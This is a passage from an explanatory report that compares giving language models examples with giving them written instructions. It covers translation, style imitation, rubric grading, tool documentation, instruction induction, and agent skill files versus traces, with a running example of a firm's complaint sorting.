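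These experiments also don't cover large models or jobs like the firm's. Davidson and colleagues left out sentiment classification and five other tasks because the written instructions for them often didn't specify the form of the answer, which examples would have made obvious.

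## Which tasks are easier to show than to describe?

Examples tend to work better than a description when nobody can state the rule briefly or the model has no words for it. If a few familiar words are enough to state the rule, a description tends to work better, especially when the rule has rare exceptions that a handful of examples would probably miss. The table sorts four tasks that researchers have tested.

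| Task | Can someone state the rule briefly? | Does the model know the words? | Do rare cases matter? | What worked better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating an unfamiliar language | No | No | Yes, many words are rare | Example sentences |
| Writing like a particular person | No | Partly | Not much | Samples of their writing |
| Grading answers to a statistics question | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | A specific written rubric |
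| Using 200 unfamiliar commands | Yes, one command at a time | Yes | Yes | Documentation |

### Teaching a rule to another person

The most direct comparison of showing and telling is an experiment on people. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) paired 416 participants as teachers and learners in an online game. The learner had eight seconds to steer a character around the screen and collect objects, each worth plus or minus one point. The objects were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, and only the teacher could see their values. After each of ten rounds, some teachers sent the learner a text message, while others replayed the round as the learner watched. At the end, the learner had to give the value of all eight kinds of object.

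In the easiest version, a single feature determined an object's value, so blue objects might be good and pink ones bad. Harder rules combined features, such as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". Learners did worse on the harder rules with either method, but the drop was larger for those who had only watched. These learners also tended to settle on a rule that was too simple. After seeing a teacher collect mostly triangles, for instance, a learner might decide that all triangles were good.

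The team then ran the game with 568 more people and hid the colours, shapes and fillings from some teachers, who could see only where the good objects were. Those who taught by message had to write things like "top left the top 2 are negative", and their learners did much worse. Demonstrations worked about as well as before, because a teacher can collect the good objects without knowing what they have in common.

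The table shows the learners' average scores in an earlier version of the game, from *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020). The scores give a rough idea of the size of this effect.

| Method | Teacher sees colours and shapes | Teacher sees only values |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so messages from teachers who couldn't see the colours and shapes apparently didn't help.

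The appliance firm's clerks are in a similar position to those teachers. They can easily provide sorted complaints, but the learner then has to work out the rule. In the 2023 study, teachers who demonstrated the harder of two rules found the game easy, while their learners found it difficult.

These results apply only partly to language models. The rules involved three visible features, and the learners couldn't ask questions. A language model starts a task with much stronger expectations and can read hundreds of examples at once. Still, for any learner, a few examples may fit several rules, and a description is useful only if both teacher and learner understand its words.

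*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (Yu, Goodman and Mu, 2023) reports a similar pattern in small neural networks that learned to teach each other from scratch. With three colours and three shapes, two well-chosen demonstrations prepared the student network for new situations better than a message of ten invented symbols. With more colours and shapes, the message worked better. The networks had no human vocabulary, so people's ready-made words can't be the only reason messages work better on harder tasks.

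### Learning a language from a grammar book

In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues created a test called Machine Translation from One Book. It uses Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the web. Models receive a grammar book, a word list and, according to *Cartridges* (2025), 375 pairs of sentences in Kalamang and English. With this material they could translate to some extent, which suggested that they could learn a language from a written description.

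But the grammar book also contains more than 1,000 translated examples. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated these examples from the explanations and gave each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored 100 translations by how many short sequences of letters and words each shared with a reference translation, with 100 points for a perfect match.

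| Material in the prompt | Approximate length in words | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations | 81,000 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples | 18,000 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 100,000 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples chosen for each sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

For translation into English, the examples worked as well as the whole book. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when the researchers added word-by-word translations to the example sentences. Scores also closely followed the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt, so the book's explanations may have helped mainly by supplying extra Kalamang words.

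The last row of the table also supports this. For every word in a new sentence, the researchers looked up five examples with the same or a similar word. These examples, 800 words of text in total, were more useful for translation into Kalamang than the entire book. Choosing examples this way also makes the prompt less likely to lack a rare word that the model needs.

Grammatical descriptions did help with another task, in which Gemini had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a scrambled one. Adding a list of the language's features, such as its word order, to the examples raised accuracy by up to 3%. The list used terms that linguists apply to all languages, and Gemini probably knew these already, even though it didn't know Kalamang.

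The translation test may underestimate what a model can learn from explanations. The grammar book is meant for linguists, not for people learning to speak Kalamang. The researchers also told Gemini to put its translation on the first line, so it couldn't work through the rules first. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, models used descriptions much better when they could reason before answering, so a reasoning model might also learn more from a grammar book.

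### Imitating a writer

Models have a large vocabulary for describing style, but a person's writing has more small habits than a short description can cover. In *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*, Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026) gave three models four texts by the same author and asked them to write a research abstract, a product review or a Reddit post as that author would.

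In one version, the model filled in a form covering 28 aspects of the author's style, such as sentence length, hedging and typical endings, and then wrote from the form alone. The results were worse than with the original texts in all 27 comparisons, across three models, three kinds of writing and three measures.

But this comparison probably favours the original texts, because the measures count how many words the output shares with what the author actually wrote. The researchers had also picked the author's most relevant earlier texts, which could supply vocabulary on the subject as well as a style to imitate.

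The form was more useful for revision. When a model wrote a draft from the samples and then revised it twice using the form, it scored 10.2% higher on average than with an ordinary prompt containing the same samples. But telling the model to think about the author's habits before writing worked nearly as well. The forms could also be wrong about an author. One listed the first person as something to avoid, but the author's next abstract included "we propose".

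Kim and Jurgens (2026) got better results from describing a writing style than from showing samples of it (*Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*). They had models write 1.8 million texts from known style instructions, then trained a system to infer the instructions from a text. A typical output was "uses poetic descriptive style, uses anaphora in sentence beginnings". An 8-billion-parameter model came closer to the style of human-written texts when it followed these inferred instructions than when it imitated the texts directly.

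Kim and Jurgens measured closeness with the same representation of style that their system used as input, but two other measures gave similar results. Samples may therefore beat descriptions in other studies partly because the descriptions are poor. When the 8-billion-parameter model described a text's style without the trained system, its descriptions matched the true instructions less well than randomly chosen instructions did.

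A style is easier to describe if it has a name. In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play users with tastes such as emojis or the style of an old radio broadcast. Adding a description inferred from the users' writing improved results by up to 9% over samples alone, though real people's styles are seldom so easy to label.

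Samples may convey a style better than a description does, but models given a few samples still often imitate ordinary people's writing badly. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave six models five texts from each of 400 everyday writers. The models partly matched the writers' styles in news articles and emails but struggled with blogs and forum posts. More samples helped only a little. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also found that examples brought models' writing only slightly closer to human writing.

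### Grading with a rubric or past verdicts

Grading also involves judgement, but graders often have a rubric, a written description of what an answer needs for each mark. In *Concept-based Rubrics Improve LLM Formative Assessment and Data Synthesis*, Wei, Beckman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini mark students' answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect. They gave it either a rubric for the question or up to five graded answers for each mark.

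Accuracy rose with each additional example. Rubrics still did about 10% better than examples on one set of statistics questions and 8% better on another. But on a set of school questions, the rubric was among the worst prompts tested.

The wording of the rubrics probably explains much of this difference. One statistics question asked how to test whether a student has a good ear for music. Its rubric awarded full marks if the answer "names or paraphrases a binomial procedure" or something similar. The rubric for one of the school questions awarded full marks if the answer "fulfills all the requirements of the task", which gives a grader little guidance. The firm's instruction is vague in the same way.

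A longer rubric isn't necessarily better. *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2025) found that three of four models graded essays about as accurately with a simplified rubric as with a detailed one. The fourth graded less accurately as the rubric became more detailed.

Rubrics and examples can also make up for each other's weaknesses. In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), a study of a bioinformatics course, models that saw only graded examples scored answers too generously. Examples were enough for the simpler questions, but the harder ones needed a rubric, and using both gave the best results.

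*Autorubric* (2026) reports a smaller benefit from combining the two. Adding five graded examples to a rubric raised accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7% on 819 grading decisions. The examples corrected 54 decisions but made 32 others wrong.

*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which a few examples near the boundary between two scores made models follow a rubric much more closely. Such examples can help where the rubric's wording is vague. If a rubric requires an answer to be "mostly complete", for instance, a borderline case shows how much a student can leave out.

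### Using tools from their manuals

Software commands are easier to describe, because each has a fixed form and usually a manual. In *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models*, Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on 200 commands for Google's cloud services. They renamed the commands so that models couldn't rely on memory. For example, the command for creating a virtual machine changed from "gcloud compute create" to "llmvm compute make".

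The models answered 50 requests that each needed at least two commands. The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 1, counting both missing and unnecessary commands as mistakes. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo scored 0.13 with no help, 0.19 with the best set of demonstrations and 0.45 with documentation. Adding demonstrations to the documentation lowered the score slightly, to between 0.42 and 0.44.

In one request, the model had to copy data and specify a port (a numbered channel for a network connection). The demonstrations often included copying, but not the option for setting the port, so the model incorrectly used "-P", which works in a similar Linux command. With the documentation, it correctly used "--port".

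The documentation for all 200 commands was too long for the prompt, so a search program selected the most relevant parts for each request. This selection probably helped, and gpt-3.5-turbo scored best when it received about 600 words. Documentation may be less useful if the search program misses the relevant parts.

Demonstrations had less of a disadvantage when there were fewer tools. On a test with 9 tools, documentation alone worked about as well as documentation with 16 demonstrations, and on a test with 20 tools, it worked about as well as documentation with 12. Without documentation, scores depended heavily on the number of demonstrations in the prompt.

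### How often would examples miss a rare case?

The missing port option is an example of a more general problem. If a type of case makes up a share p of all inputs, the chance that n random examples contain none of that type is

P(missing) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a type of input makes up 2% of all inputs, the chance that 16 random examples include none of that type is 0.98¹⁶, or about 72%. The table gives this chance for other shares, and the number of examples needed for a 95% chance of including at least one.

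| Share of inputs | Chance of missing it with 16 examples | Examples needed for a 95% chance of including it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 29 |
| 5% | 44% | 59 |
| 2% | 72% | 149 |
| 1% | 85% | 299 |

Suppose the firm has recalled a toaster, and the clerks mark every complaint about it "urgent", even if the customer only dislikes the colour. If these make up 2% of complaints, 16 random examples will probably include none of them, in which case the model cannot infer the rule. The firm can solve this with one sentence: "Any complaint about the recalled toaster is urgent."

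A single example might not be enough either, because in the earlier calculation the model needed two before it favoured the clerks' habit. The chance of getting at least two recall complaints among 16 random examples is about 4%. To have a 95% chance of getting three, the firm would need more than 300 examples.

The problem grows with the number of exceptions. If the firm had ten exceptions, each covering 2% of complaints, 16 random examples would leave out about seven of them on average. An instruction could cover all ten in ten sentences, although the model might not follow every one.

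The firm could still ignore a rare case if mistakes on it do little harm. Getting every recall complaint wrong would lower overall accuracy by at most two percentage points. But one of those complaints could come from a customer whose toaster is about to catch fire, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether an exception matters.

In Yu and colleagues' simulations, students learned more from examples the teacher had selected than from random ones. *Showing versus Doing* (2026), which reports a 2016 experiment, found that people naturally adjust their demonstrations when they want to teach. Participants moved across a grid of coloured and plain tiles. When they were trying to show someone else how the task worked, they visited a wider variety of tiles and retraced their steps more often than when they were only doing the task.

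But people don't always do this. In the 2023 experiment by Sumers and colleagues, 75% of demonstrations simply achieved the highest possible score for the round. A clerk who picks typical complaints for the prompt may likewise leave out the exceptions.

Anyone who includes a rare case on purpose must already know that it exists, and can often write a rule for it. Examples are more useful for exceptions that the clerks can recognise but not explain. The firm could ask them to set aside any complaint whose label would surprise a new colleague, then add those complaints to the prompt.

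## Can a model write down what it has learned from examples?

A model can often write down only part of what it has learned from examples. Models sometimes learn a task well and then describe it wrongly, or describe what they would have expected before seeing any examples. This matters when one instance briefs another in words. Suppose an instance has spent the morning reading complaints that the appliance firm's clerks have sorted. If its message doesn't mention customers who write twice, the next instance can't learn about them from it.

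### From five examples to an instruction

In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) gave models five examples of a task and had them write the instruction. The prompt described a friend who had received an instruction and five inputs, and listed the friend's outputs. The model then had to complete a sentence beginning "The instruction was". The 24 tasks included adding numbers, translating words and making sentences more formal.

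The researchers scored each instruction in two ways. One score measured how closely it resembled instructions people had written from the same kind of examples. The other, execution accuracy, measured how often a model got new cases right when given only the instruction. Execution accuracy is the better test, because GPT-3 sometimes wrote instructions such as "Write an output for every input", which resembled human-written ones but were usually useless.

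Instructions written by the largest InstructGPT model had an average execution accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 66.4% for instructions written by people. The original GPT-3 of the same size reached only 6.5%, and no smaller model exceeded 9%. The largest InstructGPT model carried out all the instructions, so these differences come from the instructions themselves. A model apparently had to be both large and trained to follow instructions before it could write useful ones.

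InstructGPT could do some tasks from examples much better than it could describe them, and in one case the reverse was true:

| Task | Accuracy with five examples | Most common instruction | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a sentence in the passive | 100% | Swap the subject and the object | Leaves out the change to the verb |
| Give the opposite of a word | 83% | "Reverse the input" | The receiver reversed the letters |
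| Give the plural of a word | 99% | Add "s" | Wrong for many words |
| Rate how similar two sentences are | 15% | Rate their similarity from 0 to 5 | None, although the model seldom gave the right rating |

For the passive, 98% of the instructions would turn "The authors supported the scientist" into "The scientist supported the authors", which means something else. For opposites, the receiver took "reverse" literally rather than as the sender intended, even though both were the same model.

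A receiver can also make up for a bad message, so its success doesn't prove that the sender stated the rule. In one case, InstructGPT changed "life" to "lives" even though the instruction was to add "s". GPT-3's most common instruction for the passive was "The friend wrote the following output:", which doesn't describe the task. It happened to make InstructGPT rephrase sentences in the passive, so it worked better than the instructions InstructGPT wrote itself.

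### Choosing among many instructions

Honovich and colleagues took only one instruction for each set of examples. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, had the model write many and choose between them. This was the original version of APE, one of the methods that Wan and colleagues later compared with well-chosen examples. It has three steps:

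1. The model reads a few examples and writes about 50 candidate instructions.
2. The receiving model tries each candidate on labelled cases, without seeing the examples.
3. The program keeps the candidate that gets the most cases right.

With InstructGPT, the chosen instruction beat the single instruction on all 24 tasks and did at least as well as instructions written by people. It scored 81.0% when averaged over the middle half of the results, compared with 74.9% for the instructions people wrote.

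Selection matters because the candidates vary so much. All of InstructGPT's instructions for forming plurals worked reasonably well, but half of its instructions for picking out the words in a sentence that begin with a given letter were off topic. Accuracy rose with the number of candidates, though by less each time, and reached the human level at 64. Having the model write variations on the best candidates added little.

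The single-instruction scores therefore understate what InstructGPT could put into words. Testing also exposes misunderstandings, since an instruction like "Reverse the input" scores badly if the receiver reverses the letters. But a sender can test instructions only if it has labelled cases and can run the receiver many times, and selection can't help if none of the candidates contains the rule.

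More recent methods change what the model reads before it writes an instruction. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) has a model write a strategy for each example question, then combine the questions and strategies into one instruction. The method doesn't need labelled answers, which helps when labels are scarce. It wouldn't suit the firm, though, because the clerks' habit shows only in the labels.

### When the instruction comes from the prior

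A model can write a sensible instruction without using the examples. Liu, Yu and He (2024), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, tested this on five tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews, funny Reddit posts and signs of pneumonia in X-rays. They told GPT-4o the task and had it write five hypotheses about what distinguishes the two classes. Some prompts also included 30 labelled examples. GPT-4o then used each hypothesis to classify new cases.

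The best hypothesis averaged 68.56% with examples and 68.62% without. Two other models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also did about as well without examples. When people compared pairs of hypotheses on three of the tasks, they slightly preferred those written without examples.

Reversing every label in the examples usually changed accuracy by less than three points. The largest drop, about 4.5 points, was on hotel reviews. In a separate test with several hypotheses at once, reversing the labels affected nearly half of the predictions on that dataset, so the examples influenced what GPT-4o wrote there more than the drop in accuracy suggests.

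The researchers also asked the model to describe positive reviews and list the examples that supported its description. They replaced up to five of the six positive examples with negative ones. The model still described positive reviews in the usual way and left the negative examples off its list.

These were familiar subjects, and the prompt named the task, so the result may not apply to a private rule. The examples could also have contained useful information that GPT-4o failed to extract, since a score of 69% on a two-way choice leaves plenty of room to improve. Labelled cases did help a little when the researchers used them to score hypotheses and had the model improve the best ones, which raised the average to 70.4% without examples in the prompt and 70.2% with them.

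The firm risks getting a guide that only looks as if it came from the clerks' decisions. A model might write that complaints are urgent if they involve spoiled food, a broken appliance or a risk of injury. This rule fits most of the sorted complaints, but the model could have written it without reading any of them. To check, the firm could have another instance of the model write a guide from the task description alone. If that guide works just as well on complaints from repeat customers, the first one probably doesn't describe the clerks' habit.

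### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

A model may also pick up a pattern from its prompt but be unable to apply it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and showed models a long list of the words reached by moving at random between neighbouring squares. As the list grew, the models' internal activity came to reflect the grid, with words on neighbouring squares producing more similar activity.

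The models then saw examples of a move, such as two squares down, and had to apply it to another word. Open models with up to 27 billion parameters got about 40% right on a grid of 16 squares. When the prompt gave the coordinates of every word instead, some scored above 75%. So they could often learn the move but had trouble using the grid they had inferred.

Reasoning models had a similar problem. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did fairly well on some tasks when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates. When Lepori and colleagues asked them to describe the hidden structure, they often identified a grid of the right size. The marking was lenient, because a description could pass without placing a single word correctly.

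More examples can help with this problem. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* used the same kind of task and added solved cases from other networks. A simple classifier could read the new network from the models' activity equally well with or without these cases, but the models made better predictions with them. Erasing the information about the network also hurt predictions more when the solved cases were present, which suggests that the models were relying on it more. The experiment measured only predictions, so it doesn't show whether solved cases would also help a model describe what it has inferred.

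### How well do newer tests find that models state rules?

Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, compared how well models use a rule with how well they state it. Each item had seven or eight features, each of them low, medium or high, and a hidden rule decided whether the item helped or hurt. For example, an item might help only if three particular features were all low or medium. The models saw 100 or 200 labelled items. The researchers checked whether these items ruled out every other possible rule, and found that they did in all but one case.

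Four open models with 24 to 72 billion weights labelled 67 to 83% of new items correctly from the examples. The rules they wrote down gave only 50 to 63% accuracy on such items (guessing would give 50%). The models listed nearly every feature as relevant and never identified exactly the right set. They did much better when the researchers gave them the correct rule, so applying a rule was not the main difficulty. Reasoning before writing a rule did not reliably improve it.

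The models may have failed to state the full rule because they never learned it. A model could beat chance by comparing each new item with similar examples. None of the four is a reasoning model, so newer reasoning models may do better.

Training a model with 7 billion weights to state rules raised the share it got completely right from none to 96%. But its accuracy at labelling items from examples fell from 64% to 50%, so it had learned to state rules but not to use them to label items. Training on both tasks brought it to 97% on rules and 98% on labels.

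*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash, in a text game. In some versions, the player had to choose the weapon that would defeat a guardian. The right weapon depended on the guardian's class and role, and the player had to work out the rule from records of earlier journeys. Other versions hid a rule about which steps to take. Seven people beat the strongest model by 30% on stating the rules and by 13% on playing efficiently. With so few people, these gaps are rough estimates.

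Models that stated the rules better also tended to play better, with a correlation of 0.54. Some, however, played fairly well but could hardly state the rule. In one version, their success followed the odds of picking the right weapon by copying one from the records. A model that copies this way may have learned no rule it could pass on.

Other experiments found closer agreement between what models write and what they do. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), models solved visual puzzles and stated the rule in the same response. The rule nearly always matched the model's answer, even when the answer was wrong, so a rule that matches isn't necessarily correct. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) found that a model's stated rules were highly consistent with its classifications. Writing the rule and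 the answer together may make them agree. *Beyond Prediction*, which found less agreement, asked for them separately.

### Telling three failures apart

If a receiver does badly, the sender may not have learned the rule, may have learned it but left it out of the message, or may have stated it in words that the receiver misread. Researchers could tell these failures apart with a rule they already know. For the firm's rule, they could write 100 pairs of complaints that differ only in whether the customer has written before. All of them would be routine from a first-time customer. The test would have four parts:

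1. The sender reads the clerks' sorted complaints and labels the new ones.
2. The sender writes an instruction, and a person who doesn't know the rule follows it as literally as possible.
3. A new instance labels the complaints using only that instruction.
4. Another new instance uses a correct instruction written by the researchers.

The scores below are invented to show the pattern for each failure. A model that ignores whether the customer has written before would score 50%.

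| Failure | Sender with examples | Person with the message | New instance with the message | New instance with the correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not learned | 50% | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Learned but not stated | 95% | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Stated but misread | 95% | 95% | 50% | 95% |

If the last score is also low, the receiver can't reliably carry out even a clear instruction. For example, *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive, and told it to scan from left to right until it found a counterexample. The instruction helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as the sequences got longer.

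A low score in the first part may not mean the model failed to learn the rule, because Lepori and colleagues found models that held information they couldn't use. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity could look for the rule there. Others could add more solved cases and see whether the score improves.

Each failure has a different remedy. A sender that hasn't learned the rule needs more examples that distinguish the rule from the usual convention. A sender that has learned the rule but can't state it could attach some of the clerks' decisions about repeat customers to its message. A misread instruction needs new wording, which the sender should test on a new instance before relying on it.

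## Should an agent pass on records of its work or written guidance?

Written guidance seems to work better in most cases, as long as some of the runs it is based on succeeded. In one direct comparison, agents usually did better with a guide based on five earlier runs than with tidied records of the same runs. Records can also help, especially if a program picks out successful ones that resemble the new task. Agents did worse with guides they had written without doing the task first.

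### Traces and skill files

Most of the examples so far have been short, such as a complaint with its label. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A demonstration of its work is a trace, which records every step, including tool calls and mistakes.

In one task used by Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, an agent had to speed up a slow online shop. These lines, shortened here, come from one of its traces:

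```
api/products … status=500
api/checkout … status=200
npm run start
Error: … address already in use
```

The product page was returning a server error (code 500), although the checkout still responded. The agent tried to restart the shop, but another program was already using its network port. A second agent might learn from this to shut down the old program before a restart. It might also waste time reading about an accident that won't happen again.

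A skill file is a written guide to a class of tasks that an agent can open while it works. The skill file for the online shop included this advice:

> Convert independent awaits to Promise.all.
>
> Start promises early, await late.

The shop's program should send requests at the same time if they don't depend on each other, and wait for a reply only when it needs one.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a folder with one required text file and sometimes scripts, templates or worked examples. In its sample of about 767,000 published skills, 60% contained only one file. But because a skill may include worked examples, comparing skills with traces isn't a pure test of telling against showing.

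### The same runs in two forms

Jiang and colleagues tested which form is better for passing on experience. They used two agents, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.3-Codex and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each agent, they chose tasks that it sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and saved runs of both kinds. The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers took five saved runs of a task, in six different mixes from five successes to five failures.
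2. They cleaned up the records of these runs but kept the order of the steps.
3. They had a model turn the same material into a skill file, with headings for the steps, common failures and final checks.
4. The agent tried the same task again, five times with the records in its instructions, five times with the skill file in its workspace and five times with neither.

The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded on three sets of tasks. The "average" columns cover all six mixes, and the "all failed" columns cover only the mix with five failures.

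| Agent and tasks | Neither | Records, average | Skill file, average | Records, all failed | Skill file, all failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Terminal-Bench 2 | 59.4 | 36.5 | 69.6 | 28.4 | 51.6 |
| Codex, SkillsBench | 50.8 | 57.4 | 62.4 | 58.3 | 45.0 |
| Codex, Terminal-Bench Pro | 53.9 | 65.4 | 65.9 | 47.9 | 43.0 |
| Gemini, Terminal-Bench 2 | 50.0 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 52.3 | 47.7 |
| Gemini, SkillsBench | 47.6 | 51.7 | 61.9 | 42.9 | 41.0 |
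| Gemini, Terminal-Bench Pro | 56.2 | 60.4 | 56.4 | 47.7 | 46.2 |

On average, the skill file did better than the records in five of the six rows, but its lead varied greatly. It was 33 points for Codex on Terminal-Bench 2 and half a point for Codex on Terminal-Bench Pro. For Gemini on Terminal-Bench Pro, the records did better by four points.

For their main estimate, Jiang and colleagues compared one run of each kind in 528 matched sets, apparently all from Codex. The agent succeeded in 61.9% of runs with the skill file, 55.9% with the records and 59.1% with neither. The success rate with the skill file was 6.06 points higher than with the records (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 11.36) and 2.84 points higher than with neither, though the second interval included zero. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 528 sets as independent when they cover only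 88 tasks, each used six times.

The researchers had already cleaned and structured the records in this experiment. A raw record is longer and contains more distractions, but it may keep a useful detail that cleaning removes. The agent also had the records in its instructions from the start, but had to open the skill file itself. Some of the difference in scores may come from how the agent received the material rather than from how it was written.

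### How the skill files helped

In the online shop example, the checkout needed the customer's account, the shop's settings and the customer's profile, and it could request the profile only after it had the account. It had to contact the outside services that supplied this information and still respond within 800 milliseconds.

The agent with no earlier experience produced a checkout that responded in 7 milliseconds, which failed the test because it was too fast to have contacted those services. With the records, the agent requested the account and settings together but waited for both before requesting the profile, which took 915 milliseconds. With the skill file, it requested the profile as soon as the account arrived. That checkout took about 712 milliseconds and passed every test.

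To see whether this was typical, Jiang and colleagues had another model classify the runs. It classified the skill file as mainly giving the agent a workable procedure in 65.7% of cases, and as supplying missing knowledge in only 4.5%. Agents ran out of time in 10.6% of runs with the records and 4.4% with the skill file, but they misapplied or ignored the skill file in 10.0% of runs.

Brevity alone probably doesn't explain the skill files' advantage over the records. On Terminal-Bench 2, Gemini succeeded in 79.2% of runs with skill files based on five successes and 62.3% with the matching records, but only 59.2% with a brief template listing what to check and 47.7% with a short plan drawn from the task description. Agents also processed more tokens (words or parts of words) with the skill files, about 522,000 per task on 83 matched tasks, compared with 426,000 with the records.

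### When every earlier run failed

Skill files based on five failed runs did worse than no help for both agents on all three sets of tasks. The records did better than these skill files in five of the six cases, possibly because the prompt for writing a skill file always required a list of steps. If no run had found a method that worked, the model had to guess at one, and the skill file then presented the guess as advice, while the records showed what the agent had tried.

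Telling the model which runs had succeeded also helped. Jiang and colleagues wrote a second version of each skill file without giving the model this information. For Codex, providing the outcomes led to better results in 13 of the 15 comparisons that included a failed run. For Gemini on Terminal-Bench 2, success fell from 74.6% to 40.0% when the model wasn't told which three of the five runs had succeeded.

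However, Gemini's success rate fell just as sharply, from 79.2% to 42.3%, when all five runs had succeeded. The model had no failures to mistake for successes in that case, so something else must have contributed. It may have written worse skill files the second time by chance.

### Guides by experts and guides without experience

An agent can get guidance from people instead of from earlier runs. Li and colleagues tested this on 87 tasks in fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science, using 18 combinations of a model and an agent program. With expert-written skill files, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

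Some of these files supplied knowledge that the agents lacked. In one task, agents had to use river data to identify places at risk of flooding, and they succeeded 1.9% of the time without help. The skill file named the standard statistical method for such estimates and explained how to run it, which raised success to 68.5%. Jiang and colleagues' skill files could offer less new knowledge because they came from the same agent's work.

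The average gain is probably larger than an ordinary user would see, because Li and colleagues chose high-quality skill files and rejected tasks on which the files made no measurable difference. Even so, the files lowered success on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some led the agent to use a complicated method when a simpler one would have worked. Length may also matter. Success rose by 19.0 points on tasks with files in the shortest quarter, but by only 0.7 points on the five tasks with the longest files. These were different tasks, though, so length may not fully explain the gap.

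The researchers then had agents write their own skill files. They let one session of the agent look at the task and its workspace, and told it to write a guide without solving the task. A new session then tried to solve the task with that guide. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded.

| Agent | No skill file | Own skill file | Expert's skill file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
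| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

The agents' own skill files lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 points. Li and colleagues read a small number of traces to find out why. In 10 of 12 traces from Codex and Gemini, they found no sign that the agent had opened the skill file. In Claude Code, writing the guide sometimes took time away from the task. In one case, the first session produced a correct 3D model, but the run ended before the second session could submit one.

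Some of the guides also stated errors as fact. In a task about a 3D scan, the agent wrote in its guide that the measurements were in millimetres and added a conversion, which made the final mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The expert's guide warned against this assumption. Li and colleagues later changed the marking to also accept answers based on millimetres, which weakens this example.

These results show that the whole procedure worked badly, but not how good the advice was, since agents often never read it. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) removed that problem by putting guides directly into the prompt. They tested 13 models on 382 workplace tasks, with one answer per attempt and no tools. Guides drafted by a model often did better than guides adapted from published skills, but the better of the two kinds improved results by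 only 2.8 points on average.

### Guides built from many runs

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Skill*, had a model write guidance only after it had tried the work. They tested the method mainly on spreadsheet tasks, with 200 for learning and another 200 for testing. The same model carried out every step:

1. It attempted the 200 learning tasks, using a first draft of the skill file.
2. Separate instances each read one trace and suggested changes to the draft.
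3. Further instances merged these suggestions in groups until only one set of changes remained. They had instructions to favour advice that came up in many traces and to drop advice that fitted only one.

Two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model each built and used their own skill files. The table shows the percentage of test tasks they solved.

| Skill file | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|
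| None | 27.7 | 19.0 |
| Written from the model's general knowledge | 26.2 | 20.2 |
| The same file, revised using traces | 40.2 | 24.5 |
| Written by experts at Anthropic | 48.3 | 9.7 |
| The experts' file, revised using traces | 69.8 | 29.7 |

A guide written from general knowledge barely changed the results, but revising it with traces helped both models. The experts' file helped the larger model but hurt the smaller one until the smaller model revised it. Traces can show which mistakes a particular model tends to make, which an expert may not know.

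Many of the successful revisions were simple habits, such as recalculating the formulas after changing a spreadsheet and reading the results back, or checking that the answer was in the right cells.

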